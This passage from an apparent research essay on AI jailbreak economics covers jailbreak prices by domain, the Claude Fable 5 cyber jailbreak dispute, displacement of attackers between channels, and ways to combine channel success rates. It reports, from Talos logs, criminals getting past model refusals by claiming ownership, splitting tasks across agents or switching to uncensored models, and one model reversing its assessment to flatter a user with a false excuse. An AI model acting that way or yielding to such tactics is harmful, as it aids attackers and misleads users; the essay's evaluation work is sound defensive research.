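
The formula in the appendix produces different prices and even a different order of domains:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
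|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

Cyber is the cheapest domain in which to jailbreak Grok by the simple average, but the most expensive of the four breakable domains by the formula. The cyber jailbreaks may have been more alike or closer to the 75% threshold, either of which would raise the formula's estimate. A developer deciding which domain to fix should compare the results of both methods before relying on either.

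The ranking of the models is much more stable than the prices. When Timm and colleagues varied the formula's settings, Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini. But without the quick check on 8 requests, the price of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards rises from $206 to $954, and Gemini's from $581 to about $6,200. FAR.AI's claim that prices vary more than a hundredfold also depends on the method, because it compares a simple average for Grok with a bound from the formula. Using the formula for both gives a gap of at least 139-fold for chemical attacks and at least 69-fold for cyber attacks.

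### What the price leaves out

The leaderboard tested fixed attacks sent through an API. It did not test fine-tuning, agents with tools or adaptive attackers. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not made as hard as possible.

Adaptive attackers have done better against earlier models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on tests with most of the leading developers, Davies reports that every system tested had universal jailbreaks, though finding them took more and more effort. A reader who sees no price for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol should therefore assume that a jailbreak exists and that FAR.AI's method was too weak to find it.

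The dollar figures cover what the providers charge for running their models. They leave out the labour of building FAR.AI's toolkit and the risk that a provider notices thousands of harmful requests and bans the account. Both would raise the price for a real attacker. But an attacker who buys or copies a working jailbreak can skip the search.

Some attackers also don't need a universal jailbreak. When the researchers repeated each request ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once on 15 of the 180 technical requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so on one, and Claude Fable 5 on none. An attacker who wanted one of those 15 answers could have gotten it from Grok for almost nothing.

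### Measuring effort in computation

The dollar price of an attack changes whenever a provider changes its rates, and an attacker who runs a model at home pays no provider. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures an attacker's effort in floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs. A model with *N* parameters needs roughly 2*NL* operations to process *L* tokens. The paper adds up the operations used by the target model, any second model that helps the attacker, and the judge.

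The result is a *risk-compute curve*. Its horizontal axis shows the average computation spent per harmful request, and its vertical axis shows the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded by that point. A steep curve means the attacker can get most of the answers with little computation.

On the base version of Tulu 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, three attacks reached a 100% success rate within ten steps, so a table of success rates would not show that they needed different amounts of computation. To succeed on half the requests, ready-made templates needed 9.2 trillion operations, prompts rewritten by a second model needed 11.2 trillion, and a search that used the target's internal calculations needed 59.3 trillion.

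The curves also show when a defence raises the cost only of attacks that nobody would choose. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models tested, the cost of the internal search rose 20-fold, but the cost of the templates rose less than threefold. An attacker would use the templates, so the smaller increase is the one that matters, and part of it comes only from bigger models taking more computation to run.

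Evaluators can't draw these curves for the four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard, because the method needs each model's parameter count. Money remains the more practical unit for closed models.

### The weakest capable model within reach

In an announcement subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. The attacker may then find a vulnerable model, settle for something less harmful, or attract attention. This is plausible, though FAR.AI did not observe any attackers.

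Attackers who do shop around pay the price of the cheapest model that they can reach and that can do the job, just as they do with channels. At FAR.AI's average prices, a task that all four models can do costs the attacker $58, using Grok. Making Claude Fable 5 ten times harder to break would not change that. If Grok matched Claude's standard, the price would rise only to $278, the price for Gemini. If Gemini also matched Claude, the price would rise above $14,200, provided that no other capable model, including an open-weight one, was cheaper.

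For a task that only Claude Fable 5 can do, the price is above $14,200 from the start, and Grok's weakness is irrelevant. The claim therefore holds only for help that many models can give. To apply it, an evaluator has to know which models can do a given task. The leaderboard doesn't show that, because its judges checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or how much they would help an attacker. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed over this kind of question.

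### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

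Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, called the jailbreak narrow. Anthropic said that the capability was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that those models could find the vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. It added that if this standard applied to everyone, developers could hardly release new models.

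Fortune (2026) reported that officials still regarded the bypass as unlocking dangerous cyber capabilities. According to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, the presidential adviser David Sacks alleged that Anthropic's chief executive had dismissed the risk and refused to fix the problem. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration did not view other models as national security threats.

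Anthropic later published the details of its comparison. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company found the same flaws with several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8. All eight models it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's report, also told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask.

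The public evidence supports Anthropic's position on the disputed outputs. But reproducing those outputs elsewhere shows only that they were not especially dangerous, not what else the same bypass could have extracted from a model with Mythos 5's abilities. To find that out, testers would have to apply the bypass to tasks that the weaker models fail. Anthropic said the bypass exposed no such abilities, but it didn't describe a test of this kind.

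The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes the jailbreak as addressed. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests, and it sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. If those findings were harmless, users lost some convenience for little gain in safety, but if they were dangerous, the filter helps only to the extent that Opus 4.8 refuses to produce them.

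### When every developer can point to another

The argument from substitutes is sound for a single breach. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere with the same effort, closing one source prevents little harm, and the developer's staff could do more good by working on a different jailbreak. A rule that ignored substitutes would also penalize a developer for answers that its competitors routinely give.

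However, if every developer uses this argument, weak safeguards stay in place. Suppose developers A and B both have models that would help 100 attackers with the same task. If only one developer fixes its model, all 100 can use the other's, so stopping them requires both fixes. Yet each developer can truthfully say that its own weakness adds no harm, so neither has a reason to fix it.

This problem affects a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic published after Fable 5 returned. The scale adds up scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery. Capability gain means how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and a jailbreak with zero capability gain gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores. For example, a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from 2021, would have been severe before anyone knew of the flaw,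 but it scores zero now that every scanner detects it.

That is reasonable for Log4Shell, because nobody can remove it from the existing scanners. But Anthropic also counts weaker AI models among the existing tools, and their developers could harden them. In the Fable 5 case, five of the eight models that reproduced the exploit were Anthropic's own. A developer could lower the severity of its next jailbreak by leaving its older models poorly protected.

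The scale may also influence what developers choose to block. Anthropic wants Fable 5's filters to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, while allowing much of what those models can already do. As competitors' models improve, the same policy would let Fable 5 do more. This would help defenders, who need to find vulnerabilities in order to fix them. The same reasoning would be much harder to justify for chemical weapons, which have fewer legitimate uses.

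It also matters who decides that a substitute exists. Gleave and a co-author write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to FAR.AI's reports of jailbreaks but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are and set their own deadlines for fixing them. FAR.AI tests models for many of these companies, so it knows the process well and would also benefit if outside testers had more influence. A shared severity scale would at least make the disputes easier to settle. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed one in November 2026 that also takes capability gain into account.

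Rating each jailbreak twice could keep the useful part of the argument. The first rating would compare the jailbreak with everything an attacker can get today, so the developer can see how urgent the fix is. The second would compare it only with what nobody can withdraw, such as public scanners and downloaded weights, and would leave out any model that its developer could still harden. If a jailbreak scores low on the first rating and high on the second, several developers need to fix it together.

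FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, published with the leaderboard, avoids the problem differently. It calls for every developer's models to withstand common attacks that other companies' deployed models already resist. Google and SpaceXAI could not use each other's weaknesses as an excuse, because Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had resisted the same 1,500 attacks.

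## Estimating how many attackers will change channel

The price of each channel shows how much an attacker would save by leaving a hardened channel for a cheaper one, but not how many attackers will leave. The *displacement share* measures that after a fix:

displacement share = rise in attacks through other channels ÷ fall in attacks through the hardened channel.

Suppose a developer counts 1,000 attacks a month through single prompts and 500 through all other channels, including other companies' models. After it adds a filter for single prompts, attacks through that channel fall to 400 and attacks through the others rise to 650. The displacement share is 150 ÷ 600 = 0.25, and the total falls by 450 attacks instead of 600.

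If attacks through the other channels had dropped to 440, the rise would be −60, the share would be −60 ÷ 600 = −0.1, and the total would fall by 660. A negative share means spillover protection. A share of 1 means the total has not changed, and a share above 1 means it has grown.

The developer should measure both the rise and the fall against what would have happened without the fix. If attacks of every kind were growing by 10% a month, it should have expected 1,100 and 550. With the first set of results, the fall is 700 and the rise is 100, so the share is 0.14 instead of 0.25. The share also means little if the fix barely worked, because dividing by a fall close to zero can give almost any number.

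Counting attacks gives each one equal weight, regardless of how much harm it does. If attacks do three times as much damage after moving to another channel, a fix increases total harm when more than a third of the attacks it blocks move. If attackers have to fall back on a much weaker model, the fix can reduce harm even when all of them move.

### Metal detectors and hostage-taking

Nobody has published a displacement share for an AI safeguard, but researchers in other fields have counted attacks before and after a defence was introduced. US airports introduced metal detectors in early 1973. The economist William Landes later estimated that mandatory screening and a higher chance of arrest had prevented 41 to 67 hijackings by the end of 1976, a period in which 11 took place.

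Landes counted only hijackings, but Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, also studied other kinds of terrorist attack, using quarterly figures from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model predicts the number of each kind of attack from the recent numbers of every kind, and tests whether the numbers shifted when a policy began. Metal detectors reduced hijackings, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges increased. In the long run, fortifying embassies also reduced sieges but increased assassinations.

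The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes the switch from hijackings to kidnappings and other hostage-taking as one for one, which is a displacement share of about 1. According to NSF, the US science funding agency, Sandler concluded that attacking people instead of facilities may have led to fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people.

Enders and Sandler also found complements, which are kinds of attack that rise and fall together. Incidents involving diplomats fell after the metal detectors were introduced, although the detectors were not meant to protect diplomats. One defence can therefore cause displacement to some channels and spillover protection on others, and an evaluator who measures only one other channel may see either effect.

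The terrorists in these figures were unusually committed, and ordinary criminals might have given up. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) compared the two groups using records of 828 attempted hijackings before 1986. They estimated that after February 1973 the rate of new attempts fell by about 63% for hijackers with no terrorist purpose and by about 47% for terrorists. Only the first fall was statistically significant, and they concluded that the policies had deterred ordinary hijackers but not terrorists.

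The evidence for that contrast is weak. The estimate for terrorists rests on 123 hijackings, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a 76% fall to a 17% rise. Chance could easily produce the difference between the groups, as Dugan and colleagues acknowledge. They also had to treat three policies as one because all three began in January and February 1973, too close together to separate. Any study that dates the effect of metal detectors from that quarter may therefore include the effects of other measures.

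### What criminologists found

Most research on displacement concerns ordinary crime, and its results are more encouraging. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit, for example by changing locks or lighting. Many of the evaluations checked for several kinds of displacement. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives the results of 572 such checks.

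| What the offender might change | Checks | Displacement found | Spillover protection found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (35%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Spillover protection was at least as common as displacement only in the checks on place, though criminologists often cite the bottom row as evidence that this is true in general. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared 84 times (28%) and spillover protection 52 times (17%). Switching from prompts to fine-tuning, or from one company's model to another's, looks more like changing method or target than changing location. The reassuring result may therefore not apply to AI, although the evidence on method is limited to 49 checks.

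The 26% is the proportion of checks that found some displacement, whether one burglar in ten moved or all of them did, so it is not a displacement share. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each case was "consistent with" displacement, and advises treating the figures as a general guide. Thirteen of the studies provide better evidence on size because they had enough data to compare crime in the protected area with crime nearby. When crime moved, the increase nearby was usually smaller than the reduction in the protected area, so the typical share was below 1.

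The researchers will have missed some displacement, because offenders may move to a district whose police keep separate records or to an offence that victims seldom report. AI developers have the same problem whenever an attacker switches to a competitor's model or a private one.

Observers can also see displacement where there was none. After police in Newport News, Virginia, closed down a street market for marijuana, people claimed that the trade had moved to another drug market. A closer look showed that the second market was smaller and sold heroin, and that none of the marijuana dealers worked there. Similarly, attacks through tool outputs may rise after a developer hardens user prompts, but this is not displacement if the people responsible are different from those who attacked through user prompts.

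### Chip cards and remote fraud

Payment card fraud is a closer parallel to AI, because the fraudsters wanted money, had a second channel available and could often use it without leaving home. A chip makes a card hard to counterfeit, which protects payments in shops but not those made online or by telephone, where a thief needs only the card's details. In the United States, the share of in-person card spending authenticated by chip rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016.

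*Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, a Federal Reserve study (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018), reports that over the same year in-person fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The raw displacement share in dollars is 1.17 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 1.5. Taken literally, this means that each dollar of fraud that chips prevented in shops led to about $1.50 of remote fraud.

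That estimate is too high, because remote fraud would have grown even without the chips. Americans were shopping online more each year. The published fraud totals and rates imply that remote card payments grew by about 11% from 2015 to 2016 and in-person payments by about 3%. The fraud rate for cards and cash machines together was also rising, from 7.99 cents per $100 in 2012 to 10.80 cents in 2015, or roughly 11% a year. The table shows how the share changes with the assumption about how much fraud there would have been in 2016 without the chips.

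| Assumed fraud in 2016 without more chip use | Fall in person | Rise in remote fraud | Displacement share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2015 | $0.77 billion | $1.17 billion | 1.5 |
| Grows with the value of payments | $0.88 billion | $0.80 billion | 0.9 |
| Grows with payments, and the fraud rate keeps rising by 11% | $1.28 billion | $0.40 billion | 0.3 |

The last row is only an illustration, because the earlier trend comes from a different survey and does not separate remote from in-person fraud. But the same official figures can support a share of 1.5 or 0.3, and because the whole country adopted chips at once, there was no comparison group to show which was right.

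There is still good reason to think that some fraudsters moved. In December 2016, before these figures came out, *Why US Card Fraud Is Now Present and Accounted For* (Cordray, 2016) predicted a shift to remote fraud because it had already happened in other developed countries. A forecast that comes true is stronger evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards, though this one supports only the direction of the change and not its size.

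Gerdes and colleagues counted only fraudulent payments that went through. A developer can also calculate a share from successful attacks, or from all attempts, but should not mix the two, because a filter that stops most attacks reduces the number of successes without reducing the number of attempts if attackers keep trying.

### What makes attackers more likely to move

Displacement looked nearly complete for terrorists and modest for most street crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing names three influences that may explain the difference: how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and whether other opportunities are close by. Career criminals and people who steal for money are more likely to move than casual offenders. A shoplifter who occasionally steals from a local shop will rarely travel across town once the shop improves its security.

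An alternative also has to serve the attacker's purpose. Terrorists who wanted publicity or concessions could get them from a kidnapping, whereas a hijacker who wanted to reach Cuba gained nothing by kidnapping a diplomat. In Dugan and colleagues' figures, the rate of hijackings to Cuba fell by about 62% after the 1973 measures, but we can't assume that all the would-be hijackers turned to other kinds of attack.

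For many goals, an attacker whose request ChatGPT refuses can paste it into another chatbot within a minute, with no new skill and often no payment. Moving to a fine-tuning service takes data, money and perhaps proof of identity. An attacker who wants emails that only one company's assistant can access cannot switch models. The displacement share is therefore likely to be high for general requests that many models can answer, and lower where the attacker needs a particular system or the alternatives take more work. These predictions are based on other kinds of crime, and no AI developer has published data that test them.

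Motivation affects the calculation in a further way, because determined attackers usually make more attempts. Imagine 100 attackers who use a channel that a developer then closes completely. Twenty are determined and make 50 attempts a month each, and 80% of them move elsewhere. The other 80 are casual and make two attempts each, and 10% of them move. If those who move stay as active as before:

- the share of attackers who move is (16 + 8) ÷ 100 = 24%;
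- the displacement share, counted in attacks, is (16 × 50 + 8 × 2) ÷ (20 × 50 + 80 × 2) = 816 ÷ 1,160 ≈ 70%.

A developer could truthfully report that three quarters of attackers gave up, even though the remaining quarter continued 70% of the attacks through other channels. Evaluators should publish both figures and say what they know about the attackers who continued.

Attackers also have to notice a defence before it can discourage them. Dugan and colleagues found that the rate of new hijackings from US airports fell after the introduction of metal detectors, but not after an earlier and less visible tightening of passenger screening. They suggest that visibility explains the difference. A conspicuous ban might discourage attackers from trying other channels, while a filter that quietly returns useless answers might keep them occupied on the current one. Both possibilities are worth testing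 because they would reduce the share of attackers who change channel.

### Prompt logs from criminals' computers

The most direct evidence on AI comes from the attackers' own machines. In August 2026, Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of prompt logs and other files left behind by people using AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Some were criminals, while the intentions of others were less clear. Such files can show what the same person did with several developers' models.

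Most of the attackers had little need to change channel. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate jailbreaks. Users often just said that they owned the equipment they were attacking, or that the work was for a security competition or bug bounty, and the model complied. One man asked whether his bulk-mail operation was legal, and the model described the plan as close to phishing. When he claimed that the recipients were his former users, the model reversed its assessment and generated an excuse for him that his own data contradicted.

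Others split risky work across sessions and files. The operators of a hacking toolkit called Hephaestus divided their campaigns among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the whole objective, and Talos found almost no refusals. This may not have been displacement, because the operators seem to have designed the toolkit to avoid refusals from the start. If they never tried the undivided request, they didn't change channel, and a comparison of attacks before and after a fix would miss them.

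In one case, an attacker did switch models because the first one refused. A Spanish-speaking criminal had built an agent to find flaws in small applications that run inside Telegram, apparently to steal cryptocurrency. After spending a lot of time trying to persuade the first model to help, the criminal switched to an uncensored model, which did the same work quickly. At least once, the agent copied an application's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users.

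This is only one case, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* generalises from it: "Where models did refuse, actors switched." Talos also describes several people who apparently kept using a model after it refused. One man, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, was building tools to flood websites with traffic. He kept arguing with a model that kept objecting but had already written the basic software for him. A Portuguese-speaking operator met refusals in some conversations but got help with similar attacks in others after briefly claiming ownership. Neither had much reason to leave a model that had given them part of what they wanted.

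The Talos cases don't provide enough data to estimate a displacement share. The researchers do not say how many attackers their collection covers, how many met a refusal or how many of those gave up. No one hardened a safeguard during the study either, so there is no before and after to compare.

### Why careless criminals are a biased sample

Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reports that the researchers found the files because the hackers had accidentally exposed them online. Hackers who make that mistake probably differ from those who don't, which could bias an estimate of displacement in either direction.

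Careful attackers may be more likely to run a private model because it leaves no record with a company. The collection also leans towards users of commercial coding tools, so it will contain few people who moved to private models long ago. Both effects would make switching look rarer than it is. But someone who gave up after one refusal leaves a short log and no malicious software, so researchers have little reason to notice the case. That would make persistence look more common than it is. The published cases don't show which bias is larger.

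The same problem affects Talos' broader conclusion that safeguards gave little protection. Finished criminal projects leave more files than abandoned ones, so the collection will tend to contain attackers who succeeded. Cisco sells outside protection, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion too. The individual logs are still useful because each shows that a very simple approach worked at least once, but we can't tell from them how often it fails.

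Axios reports that some of the hackers appeared to be using AI accounts stolen from companies instead of paying for their own. After a ban, these hackers may only need to find another stolen account.

### Users who switched, stayed or came back

Developers' threat reports cover more attackers than the Talos logs, but developers usually lose track of a user at the point when the user might change channel. The clearest case of a change is still the platform that rerouted biology requests to a competitor because Claude would refuse them. Most of the other cases could be explained in several ways.

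In October 2025, Axios reported that OpenAI had identified a group it previously disrupted as one that Anthropic had recently described. The group may have moved to Claude after OpenAI banned it, or it may have used both companies' models all along. Each company has the dates of the group's first and last activity on its own models, and comparing them would help settle this.

Some attackers return to the same service after being banned. OpenAI describes a Russian influence operation that it had to disrupt again after an earlier ban. If such a group comes back through the same channel, its attacks belong in the count for the hardened channel. They make the fall in that count smaller and should not also be counted as a rise elsewhere.

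Some attackers don't change channel even when a substitute is available. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts and draw cartoons attacking American data centres and tariffs. They had to hide their location to reach ChatGPT, although they could have run capable open-weight Chinese models locally. OpenAI says it cannot determine why they chose an American model. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident for one of the groups, but it produced much of what they asked for, so they may have seen no need to leave. They may also have preferred its English.

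An attack that continues through another channel can also do little harm. The smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it, so a simple count would record complete displacement. But the posts that OpenAI traced drew almost no attention. The campaign's YouTube videos had single-digit view counts, and its operators wrote in a status report that platforms had removed almost 200 of their accounts within days. OpenAI cannot say whether the campaign would have done better with ChatGPT's help, so it is unclear how much harm the refusal prevented.

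### How to measure the share properly

The best design would be a staggered release, in which a developer randomly chooses which accounts receive a new safeguard first and compares attacks through every channel in the two groups until the rest receive it. General growth in attacks would affect both groups, so the comparison would remove its effect, which cannot be done with the chip card figures.

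The developer has to put accounts that seem to belong to the same attacker in the same group. Otherwise, someone with two accounts could switch to the unprotected one, and the developer would record a move that would be impossible after the full release. The design also delays the safeguard for some accounts, so it suits modest improvements that a company would introduce gradually anyway. It would be hard to defend when the safeguard addresses a serious weakness that criminals are already exploiting.

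The method of detecting attacks must stay the same before and after a safeguard changes. A new filter often recognises attempts that the old one missed, so recorded attacks can rise in a channel even when real attacks there have fallen. Running the new filter over stored conversations from before the change would make the two periods comparable.

To follow attackers who leave, developers would have to compare records of each attacker's dates of activity, channel, apparent goal, any refusal or ban, and whether the attack succeeded. A neutral body could match attackers across developers by their payment details or servers, so that no developer sees another's customers. These records would still miss attackers' use of private copies of open-weight models. Evidence of that use has to come from seized or exposed computers, like the Talos logs, and from interviews with offenders, who can also explain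 why they gave up.

Attack counts need to be large, because the share is a ratio of two differences and so very noisy. Suppose attacks through a hardened channel fall from 100 to 60 and attacks through the others rise from 50 to 60. The share is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. If the attacks are independent, chance variation in the counts for the other channels alone gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.8. A developer with those results could not tell modest spillover protection from nearly complete displacement. With a hundred times as many attacks, the interval would be about 0.20 to 0.30. Real attacks come in bursts from the same people, so the true uncertainty would be wider, and developers should calculate it from the number of separate attackers.

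Until someone publishes counts like these, an evaluator who needs a displacement share to calculate an overall score has to assume one. The evaluator should show how the score changes as the share varies from 0 to 1 or more.

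## Combining channel scores into one judgement

A company deciding whether to release a model, or which of two models to buy, usually wants a single figure. Evaluators can calculate one from the channel scores in several reasonable ways, and the choice of method can reverse the decision.

Suppose testers try the same 100 attacker goals through three channels and record attack success rates of 2%, 5% and 30%. The average is 12.3%, the worst-channel rate is 30%, and the any-channel rate lies between 30% and 37%. A company that accepts any figure below 15% would approve the model on the average and reject it on either of the others. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the way testers combine individual results determines what the final rate measures. Evaluators should therefore choose the formula before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one that makes the model look safest.

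### Four formulas

In the table, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the attack success rates of *n* channels, and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the prices of a successful attack through each.

| Summary | Formula | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ) ÷ *n* | 12.3% | How often would an attacker succeed by picking channels at random? |
| Worst-channel rate | max(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) | 30% | How often would an attacker succeed by using only the weakest channel? |
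| Any-channel rate | goals achieved through at least one channel ÷ all goals | 30% to 37% | What share of goals could an attacker achieve by trying every channel? |
| Cheapest price | min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) | Depends on costs | What is the least an attacker would have to spend? |

The average is the hardest to defend, because few attackers pick channels at random. Evaluators can also lower it without making anything safer. If they add a fourth channel through which no attack succeeds, the average falls from 12.3% to 9.3%. Adding a channel can never lower the worst-channel rate or the any-channel rate.

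If success through one channel is independent of success through the others, the any-channel rate is one minus the chance that all three attacks fail:

1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.70) ≈ 34.8%.

The next table shows how two possible fixes would change each figure.

| Summary | Before | After cutting 2% to 0% | After cutting 30% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 12.3% | 11.7% | 3.3% |
| Worst-channel rate | 30% | 30% | 5% |
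| Any-channel rate if independent | 34.8% | 33.5% | 9.7% |
| Possible range of the any-channel rate | 30% to 37% | 30% to 35% | 5% to 10% |

Hardening the weakest channel cuts all the rates by more than two thirds, while completely closing the strongest one barely changes any of them. Once hardening has brought the weakest channel down to 3%, the 5% channel becomes the weakest, so further work on the 3% channel would not lower the worst-channel rate.

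Comparing channels by average cost per success can lead to a different choice than comparing them by success rate. Suppose three channels have success rates of 2%, 5% and 30%, and one try costs 2 cents, 50 cents and $40 respectively. If the tries are independent, a success costs on average $1, $10 and about $133. Closing the 2% channel then raises the lowest average cost tenfold. Success rates are more informative about attackers who get only a few tries before a ban, while costs per success are more informative about attackers who can keep trying.

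### Why the any-channel rate needs results for each goal

In the example, attackers achieved 2, 5 and 30 of the 100 goals through the three channels. If the 30 include all the goals achieved through the other two channels, the any-channel rate is 30%. If no goal succeeded through more than one channel, it is 2 + 5 + 30 = 37%. In general,

max(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) ≤ any-channel rate ≤ *r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ,

with a ceiling of 100%. The separate rates can't narrow this range, because they contain no information about which goals succeeded.

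With three channels the uncertainty is only seven points, but it grows quickly as testers add channels. Ten channels with a 5% success rate each could have an any-channel rate from 5% to 50%, and independence would put it at about 40%. Assuming independence will often give too high a figure, since a mildly harmful request is likely to get through several channels and an extreme one through none. Testers can avoid the assumption by keeping a table with a row for each goal and a column for each channel, then counting the rows with at least one success. The table also shows how many goals an attacker can achieve only through a particular channel, and so how many closing that channel would prevent.

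An attacker who tries each of three channels once might do better by using all three tries on the weakest channel. If each try there independently has a 30% chance of success on every goal, at least one of three tries will succeed on about 66% of goals (1 − 0.7³), compared with 34.8% for one try through each channel. But repeating gains nothing if the same 70% of goals always fail. Testers can find out which case is closer by giving the weakest channel as many tries per goal as all the channels received together.

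The judge's mistakes also add up across channels. The automated judge in FAR.AI's leaderboard test wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers. If errors were independent, a judge with that error rate checking one harmless answer from each of ten channels would flag at least one for about 21% of goals. A person should therefore check at least one flagged answer for every goal that counts towards the any-channel rate.

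The any-channel rate also assumes that attackers can recognise their own successes. A thief can easily see whether a payment has arrived, but someone with three sets of chemical instructions may not know which would work. Chouldechova and colleagues allowed for this by calculating best-of-several success in two ways. In one, a separate scoring program picked the most promising answer and the judge assessed only that answer. In the other, the judge both picked the answer and assessed it, so the attacker effectively knew the final verdict on every answer. The separate scorer is more realistic when attackers can't easily check whether they have succeeded.

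### Earlier work on image classifiers

Researchers who attack image classifiers have counted results this way for years. Their attacker alters a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, and can choose between kinds of alteration as a chatbot's attacker chooses between channels. Tramèr and Boneh defined two error rates in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). One averages the error over the kinds of alteration. The other counts a picture as an error if any permitted alteration makes the classifier mislabel it, so it is an any-channel rate for pictures instead of goals. They considered the average less appropriate for security.

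One classifier was trained to resist tiny changes spread over the whole picture, and it labelled 71.0% of pictures correctly under that attack. Its average accuracy across that attack and a second one, which made larger changes to fewer pixels, was 44.9%. When the attacker could choose the more damaging attack for each picture, accuracy fell to 16.4%.

The study also provides evidence that failures under the two attacks were dependent. A classifier trained against both attacks averaged 64.1% accuracy, and its accuracy was still 61.1% when the attacker could choose between them. If the failures had been independent, accuracy when the attacker could choose would have been at most about 41%. Tramèr and Boneh infer that most pictures resisted either both attacks or neither. It is unclear whether attacks on language models overlap as much, since attacks through tool outputs and through fine-tuning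 have less in common than two ways of altering pixels.

In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) turned this way of counting into a standard test. They ran four attack methods on each picture and counted the classifier as fooled if at least one worked. They tested 49 classifiers from earlier papers and measured lower accuracy than those papers had reported for all but one. For 13 of them, the difference exceeded 10 percentage points.

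Most of the benefit of combining the four methods came from not having to guess the best one in advance. On one classifier, one method left 89.5% of pictures correctly labelled while another left none. The other three methods added little to the strongest one, lowering accuracy by at most about two points. One classifier's accuracy, for example, was 29.1% under the strongest method and 26.9% under all four. The four methods are more like different jailbreak techniques within one channel than like different channels, so they may overlap more than attacks on different channels would.

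Some of the classifiers, like chatbots, could give different answers to the same input. Croce and Hein ran each of these classifiers five times on the same altered pictures and, for each original picture, used the altered version that fooled it most often. Evaluators of language models can likewise run each attack several times and, for each goal, use the attack that succeeds most often. This keeps a single lucky answer from counting as a reliable attack.

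Tramèr and Boneh also found that an attacker who mixes two kinds of alteration can do better than one who chooses between them. A classifier of handwritten digits was 83.8% accurate when the attacker could either add noise to the picture or rotate and shift it, but only 62.6% accurate when the attacker could do some of each. The 37% upper limit in the example therefore applies only to attackers who use the channels separately. An attacker who puts an encoded request after an invented conversation history might exceed it. Testers should therefore test the most plausible combinations as extra channels.

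### Attack trees

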